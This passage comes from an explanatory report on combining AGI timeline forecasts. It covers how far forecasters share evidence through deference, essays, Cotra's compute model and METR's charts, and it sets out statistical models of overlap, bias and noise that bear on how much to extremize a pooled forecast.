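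Larger pools added little, much as the formula for overlapping information would suggest. Under the rule that weights probabilities, at least one pair of weaker models matched or beat the strongest model in 11 of the 16 groups. At least one trio did so in 12 groups, and the count was 11 for pools of four and for pools of five.

### When extremizing corrects hedging

In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) found a much larger factor on questions from the same benchmark. Their system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, runs ten copies of an AI agent that search the news independently. A supervising agent looks into their disagreements, and a final step called Platt scaling extremizes the resulting forecast by multiplying its log-odds by a fixed number. To see how much the final step contributes, Alur and colleagues also applied several corrections to the ten forecasts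 without the supervisor.

| Correction to the ten pooled forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None (mean) | 0.1140 |
| Log-odds average, factor √3 | 0.1085 |
| Mean, factor √3 | 0.1076 |
| Mean, correction fitted on the same benchmark | 0.1071 |
| Mean, correction fitted on a different set of questions | 0.1104 |

For the complete system, the best extremizing factor in hindsight was 2.27, even though the ten agents ran on the same underlying model with the same search tools. With that setup, one would expect their evidence to overlap heavily and the best factor to be near 1.

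Their scores allow a rough estimate of how much of this could come from private evidence. The squared error of an average equals the average squared error of its members minus their disagreement, which is D in Ranjan and Gneiting's result. A single run scored 0.1182 and the mean of ten scored 0.1140, so D was about 0.004. If the pool's forecasts had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across questions, their variance V was 0.09, and calibrated forecasters would need a slope of 1 + D/V, or about 1.05. That slope applies to probabilities and the factor of 2.27 to log-odds, but the difference in scale can't explain such a large gap.

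Alur and colleagues give a different reason, which is that language models hedge. In one example, a model forecast whether a swimming world record would still stand a month later. It estimated a chance above 99% that the record would survive any given week, then lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns. The researchers think this habit comes from training on human ratings. Averaging doesn't remove it because all ten copies hedge, but extremizing happens to move the forecast in the right direction.

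The best factor for the superforecasters who had answered the same questions was 1.72, well above the "very little or none" reported for teams in the Good Judgment Project and almost exactly the theoretical value. This is only one figure, chosen in hindsight on one set of questions, but it makes it hard to claim that skilled forecasters never need much extremizing.

The best extremizing factors on a single benchmark range from about 0.65 for some pairs of older models to 2.27 for ten copies of one model. Shared evidence can't explain that range, since the ten copies should share the most evidence and therefore need the least extremizing. The differences in over- and underconfidence between the forecasters were larger than any effect expected from shared evidence.

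### From short questions to one distant event

None of these studies scored pooled forecasts of an event decades away. The tournament questions usually resolved within months, and the example questions in Alur and colleagues' paper ran for 30 days. Shortly before an event, some people can have private evidence that makes the outcome nearly certain, such as information from a contact in a ministry or a close reading of a draft law. Hardly anyone can have evidence like that about AGI in 2050, so an extremizing factor fitted to short-term questions may be too large for distant dates.

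The habits that a fitted factor corrects may not carry over to AGI forecasts. People who answer dozens of short-term questions a year find out whether they tend to be too cautious, and a researcher can measure how much caution remains. Nobody has that record for AGI dates. Even with short-term questions, when Alur and colleagues fitted their correction on one set and applied it to another, they lost nearly half of the improvement that the fixed factor gave. They warn against extrapolating from their system's performance on one task to others that merely look related.

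Across 899 questions, a factor that is too large worsens some forecasts and improves others, and the average shows whether it was worth using. But the forecasts for AGI by 2030, 2035 and 2040 all depend on one arrival date, so a wrong factor can make all three worse, and the outcome will provide little evidence about whether the factor or the forecasters were wrong.

For the five forecasts from 2022, extremizing from 50% with d = 1.73 lowered the chance of AGI by 2030 from 20.7% to 8.9%. This makes the log score 0.84 worse if AGI arrives by then and 0.14 better if it doesn't, so extremizing improves the expected log score only if the right probability is below about 14%. An improvement from 0.370 to 0.351 on Metaculus questions about other subjects is no reason to believe the probability is that low. To judge that, a pooler would need to know what evidence the five forecasters had and how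 much of it they shared.

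## How far AGI forecasters draw on the same essays, compute models and trend charts

AGI forecasters can come to share evidence by adopting someone else's date, reading the same essay, putting their own numbers into the same model, or extending the same chart. All four are documented, but it is much harder to find out how much weight a forecaster gave to any one source.

### Whom forecasters defer to

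In October 2022, *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, a post on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, warned that people were treating one another's AGI dates as independent when the knowledge behind them might all come from the same ten or so people. One reader replied with an example from 2018. Over a dozen people had told this reader that AI was about to pass a certain threshold, and their reason was that smart people they trusted were saying so. The reader traced the claim back to Demis Hassabis. AI did pass the threshold about a year later, but the forecasts all relied on one person's evidence, so someone pooling them should not have extremized at all.

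The post also invited readers to take a survey, and *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports the answers of 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, a related site. Each respondent named the sources they deferred to most, second most and third most on AI timelines. The two most common answers were Ajeya Cotra and the respondent's own independent view, each given at least twice as often as any other. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, who had all written at length about AI risk, came next. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order slightly but left the same names at the top.

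Some of these sources are nearly the same. Clarke grouped the views of Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano with Cotra's compute model in one cluster, named after the foundation Open Philanthropy, because they depend on similar assumptions or arguments. Two of the five forecasts from 2022, Cotra's and Karnofsky's, belong to this cluster.

The survey is weak evidence of how much people deferred, because anyone could answer it and respondents didn't say how much weight they gave each source. The "own view" answers probably overstate independence, since some respondents may have liked to think they had worked out their own view. A commenter on the original post pointed out that people who hear technical reasons for a date can believe they are weighing the reasons when they are adopting the speaker's date. Clarke also suspected that some of the people named less often deferred to the few named most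 often.

The survey is also four years old, and the people ranked highest in it have changed whom they defer to. Cotra has since written that she defers heavily on timelines to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and to engineers with similar experience. Kokotajlo also partly defers to Greenblatt, and it is possible to estimate roughly how much this changed his timelines.

Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland belong to the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. One of its methods starts from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2 in August 2026 and guessed that it would be 20 when a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow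 from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings. Surveys of Anthropic staff suggested a doubling time of about 3.6 months, but Kokotajlo used five months because Lifland and Greenblatt thought progress was slower. This puts the milestone 21 months away instead of 15. His date therefore includes some of their judgement, and a pool of all three forecasts would count that judgement more than once.

### Essays that people cite

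Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* predicted in 2024 that AGI would arrive by 2027. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI progress speeds up sharply in that year. They drew on trend extrapolations, wargames, expert comments and experience at OpenAI. When they published, 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI and their medians were somewhat later, though readers often take the title as a median forecast.

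People who follow AI timelines know both essays. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of Aschenbrenner's major predictions (three on track, one clearly wrong, and the rest open or too early to judge) and cites two earlier evaluations of the same essay. But people can grade a prediction without having used it as evidence.

*AI 2027* now serves largely as a yardstick. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Assuming a pace of 75%, Kokotajlo projected automated coding in mid-2027 and moved his own forecast one month earlier in response. This small shift suggests that a forecaster can cite an essay prominently and still change very little because of it. However, his model already gave a similar answer, so the shift doesn't capture everything the scenario contributed to his thinking.

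These sources also share authors. Lifland helps lead Samotsvety, whose forecast was among the five from 2022, and co-wrote *AI 2027* and the AI Futures Project's updates. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours' review for people choosing careers, lists Samotsvety as one of five groups of experts and then cites *AI 2027* as a more recent forecast involving one of Samotsvety's leaders. A reader who came across the two forecasts separately could easily count them as coming from two groups.

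No survey has asked AGI forecasters how far either essay changed their dates.

### Cotra's compute model and its reuse

Cotra's biological anchors model, published in 2020, turns a guess about computing power into dates. It begins with the amount of computation needed to train "transformative" AI, meaning software with at least as large an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Nobody knows this amount, so Cotra spread her probability over a very wide range, using comparisons with the human brain, a human childhood and biological evolution. She then projected what developers would be able to afford each year:

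chance by year t = chance that [computation required with 2020 software] ≤ [spending in t] × [computation per dollar in t] × [software improvement since 2020]

Suppose there is a 30% chance that AGI requires fewer than 10³⁰ operations, and that available compute reaches 10³⁰ operations in 2035. The model then gives a 30% chance of AGI by 2035. Faster growth in spending would make every forecast date earlier, as would a lower compute requirement.

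Karnofsky used the results in his own forecast, which was more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and 67% by 2100. He compared three sets of numbers:

| Source | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| Biological anchors | Over 10% | About 50% by 2055 | 80% |
| Base rates for technologies | 8% | 13% | 20% |

Karnofsky called Cotra's model the forecast he found most informative. The survey he used was an earlier round of the AI Impacts survey. Three of the five forecasts from 2022 were therefore linked, because his drew on the other two sources. (The third row resembles the count of years without AGI that a pooler might use as a starting probability, so his forecast had already taken such a start into account.)

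A larger case of reuse came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast catastrophic risks over four months. Some of the tournament's questions matched inputs to Cotra's model, such as future spending on AI training. Hadshar, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, put the superforecasters' answers into the model and kept Cotra's computation requirement.

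| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's model with her own inputs, 2020 | 8% | 46% | 78% |
| Cotra's model with superforecasters' inputs | 3% | 20% | 61% |
| Superforecasters, asked directly about AGI | 1% | 21% | 75% |

The second and third rows describe different events, so their similarity up to 2050 doesn't show that two methods agree. The direct question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The superforecasters never gave a computation requirement, which *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* calls a very important driver of the results, so the second row is partly Cotra's forecast. A pooler who included both that row and Cotra's own forecast would count her requirement twice.

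Many of the superforecasters also seem to have doubted the model. In a survey after the tournament, they gave a median probability of 3.8% that transformative AI would arrive by 2070, whereas the model gives about 35% with superforecasters' inputs. Some of the gap comes from wording, since the survey defined transformative AI by growth in the world economy of more than 15% in a year. But a gap this large suggests that many of them rejected either the model's compute requirement or the step from affordable computation to an economic transformation.

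At least one tournament team consulted Cotra and Karnofsky directly. It cited Cotra, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the Metaculus pool as reasons for earlier dates, and wrote that "it may be wise to defer somewhat" to people who had thought hard about the question. It also quoted Karnofsky's three sets of numbers. One team's example doesn't show how common this was.

Forecasters can use the same model with different inputs. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* repeated the exercise with a later compute model from Epoch AI. Epoch AI's range for yearly growth in spending was 34% to 91%, while the superforecasters' range was 6% to 11%. Over ten years, spending rises about 19-fold at the bottom of Epoch AI's range and less than threefold at the top of the superforecasters' range. With spending estimates this different, their dates would have been far apart even if they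 had shared a formula.

### METR's time-horizon chart

Current forecasts rely less on comparisons with the brain and more on the measured performance of AI systems. The best-known chart comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR collects software tasks, records how long each takes a skilled person, and has AI models attempt them. For each model, it fits a curve showing how the chance of success changes with the time a person needs. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that METR reads the 80% horizon off the same curve, so the two horizons are not separate measurements. In March 2025, METR estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

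A forecaster who wants to get an AGI date from the chart must also guess what horizon would amount to AGI and whether the doubling time will stay the same. The first version of the AI Futures Project's model used the chart in this way to set the amount of training needed for automated coding. The group later listed both guesses as large weaknesses. It isn't clear what horizon corresponds to automated coding, or whether any finite horizon does, and people who disagree about the doubling time can get very different dates from the same chart.

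In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for automated coding was mid-2028, down from late 2029 three months earlier, and Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. In August the group added two alternatives to the chart, coding uplift and the revenue of the leading AI company, and gave most weight to uplift. The three methods were not fully independent. Kokotajlo, who found it striking that they independently gave basically the same answer, chose the parameters for all three himself, and the group acknowledged that its members might have leaned toward numbers that confirmed their existing views. The uplift and revenue estimates also both relied heavily on Anthropic.

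The chart reaches a much wider group through surveys. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours. The best model had a horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey opened. If that doubled every seven months, it would reach eight hours in about 17 months, in September 2027. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. The institute showed all three groups the chart, and each group's median forecast was later than the old trend implied. Before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

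The question establishes that panelists had to consider the chart, but not that they used it when they gave a date for AGI.

### One report behind several new forecasts

In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts again. The largest single reason was a different METR product, a report on how fast Anthropic was improving its models. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. After METR's report, everyone in the group thought it likely to arrive during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

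They supported the new date with several methods:

| Method | What it uses | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Recent rate of AI progress | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Self-reported speed-up from AI | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's record of how far AI handles its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per benchmark point | Growth in speed-up relative to general capability | July or December 2027 |
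| Tom Davidson's simple model | AI improving its own software | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model | METR's estimate of the acceleration due to AI | February 2027 |

"Research taste" is skill at choosing which experiments to run. None of the five simple methods extends the time-horizon chart. A pooler who tracked only that chart would wrongly conclude that forecasters had stopped relying on METR, which had supplied the group's most influential evidence.

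Other people used the same material. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's findings moved many people toward earlier dates, though his views changed little because they were already close to METR's. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data, projected near-full automation of the company's research by the end of 2027, and noted that this matched the results of other methods. The AI Futures Project's automation method appears to use the same data, so its agreement with Todd's date adds very little evidence.

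### AI models that forecasters consult

Forecasters increasingly use AI models to find and judge evidence. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), for example, scored ten predictions about AI with "a lot of help from and delegation to" the models Fable and Sol. If many forecasters use the same few models, they could share evidence and mistakes without reading the same essays.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, ran three studies of this possibility. In the first, he gave 568 resolved yes-or-no Metaculus questions to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model saw a question's title and background and returned one probability. Spiro subtracted the outcome (1 or 0) from each forecast to get its error, then calculated the correlation between the errors of each pair of models. The average was 0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation. It was 0.78 after he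 removed 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. He concludes that consulting all three models is barely better than consulting one.

The error correlation of 0.77 exaggerates how much evidence the models share, because every model's error on a question includes the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters know nothing about a set of events that happen half the time, and each says 40% or 60% according to a private coin toss. Their forecasts are unrelated, yet their errors have a correlation of 0.96. The effect is large even for forecasters who know something. On the same events, two calibrated forecasters with unrelated forecasts and Brier scores of 0.20 would have an error correlation of 0.75. The three models scored between 0.16 and 0.18, so a good part of the 0.77 would be there without any shared evidence. The error correlation therefore can't be used as the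 overlap λ in the partial-information model.

The better evidence of a shared error is that all three models overestimated the probability of "yes" on average, by 7 to 14 percentage points.

In the second study, Spiro looked for signs that AI models had influenced people. He took 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and compared the Metaculus pool from before that month with the first pool after 1 February 2023. The pool tended to move toward the AI models' answers, but it also moved toward the truth. After allowing for that, Spiro found no statistically significant movement toward the models' answers. He estimated that the pool closed about 2% of its gap to the AI forecast (0.023, with a 95% interval from −0.027 to 0.073).

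Spiro notes that the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Also, the second pool often dates from a few months after ChatGPT's launch, while the AI forecasts came from models that the public could not use until later. The result therefore provides almost no evidence about forecasters in 2026, who have had years to get used to much better models.

The third study compared errors by subject. Before ChatGPT's launch, the Metaculus pool and the AI models tended to be too high on the same subjects, with a correlation of 0.87 across five subjects. On technology questions, both overestimated the chance of "yes" by 25 points. After the launch, the correlation was −0.28. Spiro suggests that the models had learned existing human biases from their training text. If so, people and models can share errors even when nobody consults a model. This explanation is plausible, but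 the technology figures come from only 16 questions before the launch and eight after it, and the change in the correlation could easily be due to chance.

### What insiders can see

People inside AI companies have evidence that outsiders don't, including results from unreleased models. METR's work at Anthropic gives an unusually good view of how much. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks there with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. It held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also gave METR a private version of its risk report.

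METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate on an index that combines many benchmarks was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so outsiders got the conclusions without most of the reasons for them. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster.

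Judging by the published numbers, some of the private evidence seems to have mattered only moderately. Mowshowitz recounts that an earlier estimate in one of Anthropic's documents was about 1.7 times, and that data from more internal models raised it to about 1.9. That change is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure. The internal models mattered more for the shape of the trend. Their results made it hard to argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying rate hadn't changed, which someone who looked only at released models could still have argued.

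The redacted evidence could matter more, though it wasn't decisive even for people who saw it. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

An insider's forecast can therefore contain a good deal of private evidence, and 80,000 Hours argues that company leaders shouldn't be dismissed, because they have better visibility, despite their incentive to promote their own work. But colleagues at one company largely see the same internal results, so their forecasts can be far more informative than an outsider's and still repeat one another. Once METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up was published on 5 November, anyone could use it, so a pooler can now count only what the estimate leaves out as insiders' private evidence.

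### Current forecasts and the events they describe

Forecasters who follow the same news still publish very different dates, partly because they are forecasting different events.

| Forecasters | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years away |
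| Metaculus users, "weakly general" AI | An easier set of tests | Median September 2027 |
| Metaculus users, general AI | Four tests, including robotic manipulation | Median November 2030 |
| Superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at limited cost | 80% before 2100; median 2047 if it happens |
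| Experts on the same panel | The same | 80% before 2100; median 2050 if it happens |

The experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, assuming that it arrives before 2100. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039. The AI Futures Project gives at least a 35% chance before 2028 for an event that sounds harder to achieve.

Some of that gap may come from timing, since the panel answered six months before METR's report on Anthropic. Some comes from the AI Futures Project's assumption that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without a deliberate slowdown, which the panel's question doesn't include. The panel also has to agree that AGI exists, which may take years.

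Even specialists can confuse the definitions of AGI. 80,000 Hours lists the 2022 superforecasters and Samotsvety as using the same definition as Metaculus, which includes robotics, but neither group's definition required a robot in the wording that Hadshar quotes. For the superforecasters, the system had to pass a two-hour Turing test, answer expert questions, solve programming problems and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. For Samotsvety, it had to pass a Turing test against a top-5% human with access to experts.

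Company forecasts can be even vaguer. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to infer what Anthropic meant by "powerful AI" and invited corrections. On that reading, powerful AI could automate virtually all AI research, as well as the remote scientific work of most companies in most relevant fields.

The 2022 tournament suggests how much wording can matter. Its superforecasters gave a 21% chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050. In the survey afterwards, the superforecasters gave just 13%, even with a deadline of 2070, for AI that could fully and cheaply substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. Wording may not explain the whole difference, because the survey offered no reward for accuracy and more people answered it. New evidence can't easily explain it either, because most of the news between the tournament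 and the survey, including the launch of ChatGPT, pointed toward earlier dates.

### What nobody has measured

No one has published an estimate of λ, the share of one forecaster's evidence that another also uses, for any group of AGI forecasters. Clarke counted whom people said they deferred to, Spiro measured AI models' errors on other subjects, and the tournament teams recorded some of the arguments they discussed, but none of this gives λ. The missing estimate matters because the right extremizing factor depends heavily on λ.

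The Forecasting Research Institute collects written reasons from its panelists. A researcher could use these to better estimate how much forecasters rely on the same sources, by counting how many panelists cite METR's chart, a given essay or an AI model. The count would miss sources that panelists used without naming them, and it would include sources that they named but gave little weight.

A platform could learn more from changes in its users' forecasts. METR's report appeared on 5 November 2026, so Metaculus could compare each user's AGI forecast before and after that date and ask those who changed it what they had read. This would show how widely the report spread, but not how much evidence the forecasters already shared.

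## What disagreement among forecasters with the same evidence says about overlap

AGI forecasters read much of the same material, yet the five forecasts from 2022 for the chance of AGI by 2030 ranged from 12% to 29%. In the partial-information model, people who use the same information must give the same probability. Real forecasters can also disagree because they start from different beliefs or make random errors, and neither is a reason to extremize. A pooler therefore needs to know how much of the disagreement comes from different information.

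### Different parts of the same reading

Hong and Page (2009), in *Interpreted and generated signals*, distinguish two kinds of private information. A generated signal is a noisy output of the thing itself, such as a flip of a coin. An interpreted signal is a prediction someone makes from some features of a situation while ignoring others. Satopää and colleagues give the example of two people who follow the same campaign speech, one attending to its content and the other to the audience. Their overlap λ can be low even though both heard the whole speech.

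Hong and Page show that independent interpreted signals are negatively correlated in their correctness, so each forecaster is more likely to be right when the other is wrong. Suppose AGI arrives by 2035 if at least two of three conditions hold: chip supply keeps growing, software keeps improving, and governments don't halt development. Each condition independently has an even chance. One forecaster works out whether the chip condition will hold, another does the same for software, and each says 75% if it will and 25% if it won't. Each leans the right way three quarters of the time, but they are never both wrong, because when they agree, their two conditions either both hold or both fail, and that decides the outcome. If both say 75%, the correct pooled forecast is 100%, whereas two separate generated signals of the same strength would support only 90%.

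Forecasters who have read the same evidence can, in principle, justify strong extremizing, but a survey of 421 people who forecast AI progress during 2025 suggests some caution. The survey supplied background figures, but its organisers updated some of them several weeks after it opened, so not everyone worked from the same numbers. Respondents who expected rapid progress on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, gave quite different reasons. Some thought the tasks suited the new reasoning models, some said companies were optimising for this test, and others said scores usually climb fast once they start climbing. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* judges all of these arguments broadly right. Yet the median forecast was 88% and the best score at the end of the year was 80.9%, so extremizing the group's optimism would have increased the error.

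### Different starting beliefs

Now suppose two forecasters agree that recent progress multiplies the odds of AGI by 2035 by four, but one started at 5% and the other at 20%, so they now say 17% and 50%. They used exactly the same evidence, so λ is 1, yet their forecasts are 33 points apart. Averaging their log-odds gives 31%, which is what someone who started at 10% would say after counting the evidence once. Neither has private evidence to add, so the right extremizing factor is 1. The pooler may still doubt that 10% is the right starting point, but extremizing can't settle what the starting point should be.

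Forecasters can also draw different conclusions from facts they agree on. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the startup Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away, while Eli Lifland expects it much sooner. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmark scores reveal about progress toward human-level AI, rather than how fast they expect the scores to rise. A year of benchmark results does little to settle this disagreement. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted higher scores than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

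Reading the same material can widen disagreement. Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017), in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, model people who interpret ambiguous evidence according to what they already believe, then update on that interpretation as if it were a clear fact. Suppose two forecasters start at 60% and 40% and read a report that supports neither side. The first takes it as evidence for the event and doubles her odds, while the second takes it as evidence against and halves his, so they end up at 75% and 25%. A pooler who assumed that disagreement comes from private information would wrongly conclude that they had gained some, when both had read the same report. Fryer and colleagues also had people interpret research summaries about climate change and the death penalty, and the results were consistent with their model.

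Disagreement about what counts as AGI has the same effect on the spread, and again contains no private evidence about when it will arrive.

### Estimating overlap from one question

Satopää and colleagues estimate both δ, the share of the information that each forecaster uses, and λ from the forecasts on a single question. Their method relies on two features of the model: better-informed people give forecasts further from 50%, and people who share more information give forecasts closer together. They choose the δ and λ that make the observed forecasts most likely. For the symmetric model, this comes down to two short formulas:

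δ / (1 − δ) = average of the squared normal scores

λ = 1 − (variance of the normal scores) / (average of the squared normal scores)

(The variance divides by N − 1, and a negative λ counts as zero.) Here is what the formulas give for the five forecasts from 2022:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the normal scores | 0.078 | 0.072 | 0.317 |
| Average of the squared normal scores | 0.720 | 0.065 | 1.312 |
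| Estimated share δ | 42% | 6% | 57% |
| Estimated overlap λ | 0.89 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Pool before extremizing | 21% | 53% | 85% |
| Pool after extremizing | 18% | 69% | 94% |

These estimates can't all be right. They imply that the same five forecasters share nearly 90% of their information about 2030 but none about 2050, even though Karnofsky based his forecast partly on Cotra's model. The forecasters disagreed by about the same amount for both dates. The estimates differ because the 2050 forecasts lie on either side of 50%, while the 2030 forecasts are all far below it. In the model, forecasts on both sides of 50% imply that nobody knows much, so even moderate disagreement implies separate evidence. The model attributes forecasts far below 50% to knowledge rather than to a low starting probability.

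### When noise looks like private evidence

An older explanation of disagreement treats each forecast as the one correct probability plus a random error. Averaging is then the right response, because the errors tend to cancel. Satopää and colleagues find this explanation implausible in general, since everyone would have to apply the same procedure to the same data and make many small mistakes. It is more plausible for forecasters who put similar numbers into the same compute model.

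If the disagreement is noise, the formulas for δ and λ make the pooled forecast too extreme, and more noise makes it more extreme. Suppose ten forecasters all use the same evidence, which supports 70%, so the correct pooled forecast is 70%. Their errors cancel on average but give their normal scores a standard deviation of 0.25. The formulas then give a λ of 0.81 and raise the pooled forecast to 74%. With a standard deviation of 0.5, λ is 0.50 and the pooled forecast rises to 89%.

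In a comment on *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, Neyman wrote that he strongly suspected extremizing makes less sense when experts' forecasts vary less, because similar forecasts suggest overlapping information. This appears to imply that pooled forecasts should be extremized more when forecasters disagree, which is the mistake in the example of the ten noisy forecasters.

The two points fit together once the spread is divided into its sources:

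spread = private evidence + noise + differences in starting beliefs and definitions

When the spread among forecasts is small, there is usually little room for private evidence, so Neyman's advice to extremize less is sound. A large spread leaves room for private evidence but may come entirely from other sources of disagreement, so it isn't by itself a reason to extremize.

Even close agreement is sometimes weak evidence of overlap. Suppose ten forecasters are judging whether a coin is fair or two-headed, with each equally likely, and all report having seen heads. If they watched one shared flip, all ten would see heads 75% of the time. If each watched a separate flip, all ten would still see heads just over 50% of the time, because a two-headed coin always lands heads. Someone who initially thought shared and separate flips equally likely should therefore raise the probability of a shared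 flip only from 50% to about 60%.

Very large disagreement is more informative. If the standard deviation among the ten forecasters were 0.7, the formulas would imply that their forecasts together explain 109% of what determines the outcome. That is impossible, so some of the spread must come from noise or from differences in starting beliefs. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues) tests a regularized Bayesian pooling rule that uses this 100% limit. The rule weights many possible splits of the disagreement between noise and private information by how well each fits the forecasts. It usually extremizes, but with fewer than about 20 very noisy forecasters it can move the pool back toward the starting probability. Noise can therefore justify anti-extremizing, which overlap alone can't do in the symmetric model.

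### Separating bias, information and noise

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, extend the partial-information model to forecasters who make mistakes. As before, the event happens if a hidden total of all the relevant evidence is above zero. Each forecaster has her own reading of that total, which can go wrong in several ways:

- Bias is the difference between the average reading and the average total.
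- Information is the covariance between the reading and the total.
- Noise is whatever variance in the reading is left after subtracting that covariance.

They illustrate bias, information and noise with a game in which someone flips a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. A forecaster who knows neither result should say 25%. One who learns the result of the first flip says 50% after heads and 0% after tails. Her forecasts vary only because she has information. A forecaster who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time is biased and says 36% before any flip. A noisy forecaster might hear the results of two flips without realising that only one of them belongs to the game. She says 100% if both are heads and 0% otherwise. Her forecasts average 25%, as they should, but their variance is 0.1875, of which 0.0625 is information and 0.125 is noise.

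The model assumes that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise. If they did, they would correct for both, and a noisy forecaster who had corrected for her noise would be indistinguishable from a noise-free one with less information.

Separating bias from noise takes many resolved questions. Satopää and colleagues call it "difficult, arguably impossible" on a single event. In their simulations, the estimates became steadily more precise as the number of questions rose from 10 to 200, and their comparisons on Good Judgment Project data used between 87 and 191 questions. AGI forecasts for several dates can't supply such questions, because the model assumes independent outcomes and whether AGI arrives by one date is not independent of whether it arrives by another.

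The project tried to improve forecasts by training people in probability, putting them in teams, and grouping the best performers together. All these measures helped mainly by reducing noise, which accounted for about half of the total improvement, according to INSEAD Knowledge. The training included advice on avoiding biases, but bias barely changed among people who worked alone (0.46 without training and 0.45 with it, on the scale of normal scores).

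### What pooling corrected in the tournament

In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää and colleagues apply the same model to pooled forecasts, treating each pooling rule as a forecaster. Thirty days before questions resolved, averaging the probabilities of untrained individuals improved their expected Brier score by a net 0.05. Noise reduction improved the score by about 0.07, while added bias and reduced information worsened it by about 0.02. Averaging normal scores avoided nearly all of that loss because it reduced noise and left bias and information roughly unchanged.

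The regularized Bayesian rule did better still for untrained individuals. About half of its gain came from reducing noise, and the rest from reducing bias and combining information. Of these two, combining information contributed more close to resolution, and reducing bias contributed more further out. INSEAD (2023) reports a similar pattern for the project's efforts to improve forecasters, with bias mattering more early on, information later, and noise throughout.

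Satopää and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that forecasters are often about equally ignorant of the distant future. Few people had inside knowledge in 2011 of how the Syrian civil war would end, but attentive forecasters can find useful news shortly before an event. For long-range questions, they recommend giving everyone relevant base rates to reduce bias, then averaging normal scores. This suggests not extremizing AGI forecasts much, but applying it to AGI is a stretch because their longest horizon was 60 days. Employees of AI companies may also have useful private evidence about 2028, even if not about 2050.

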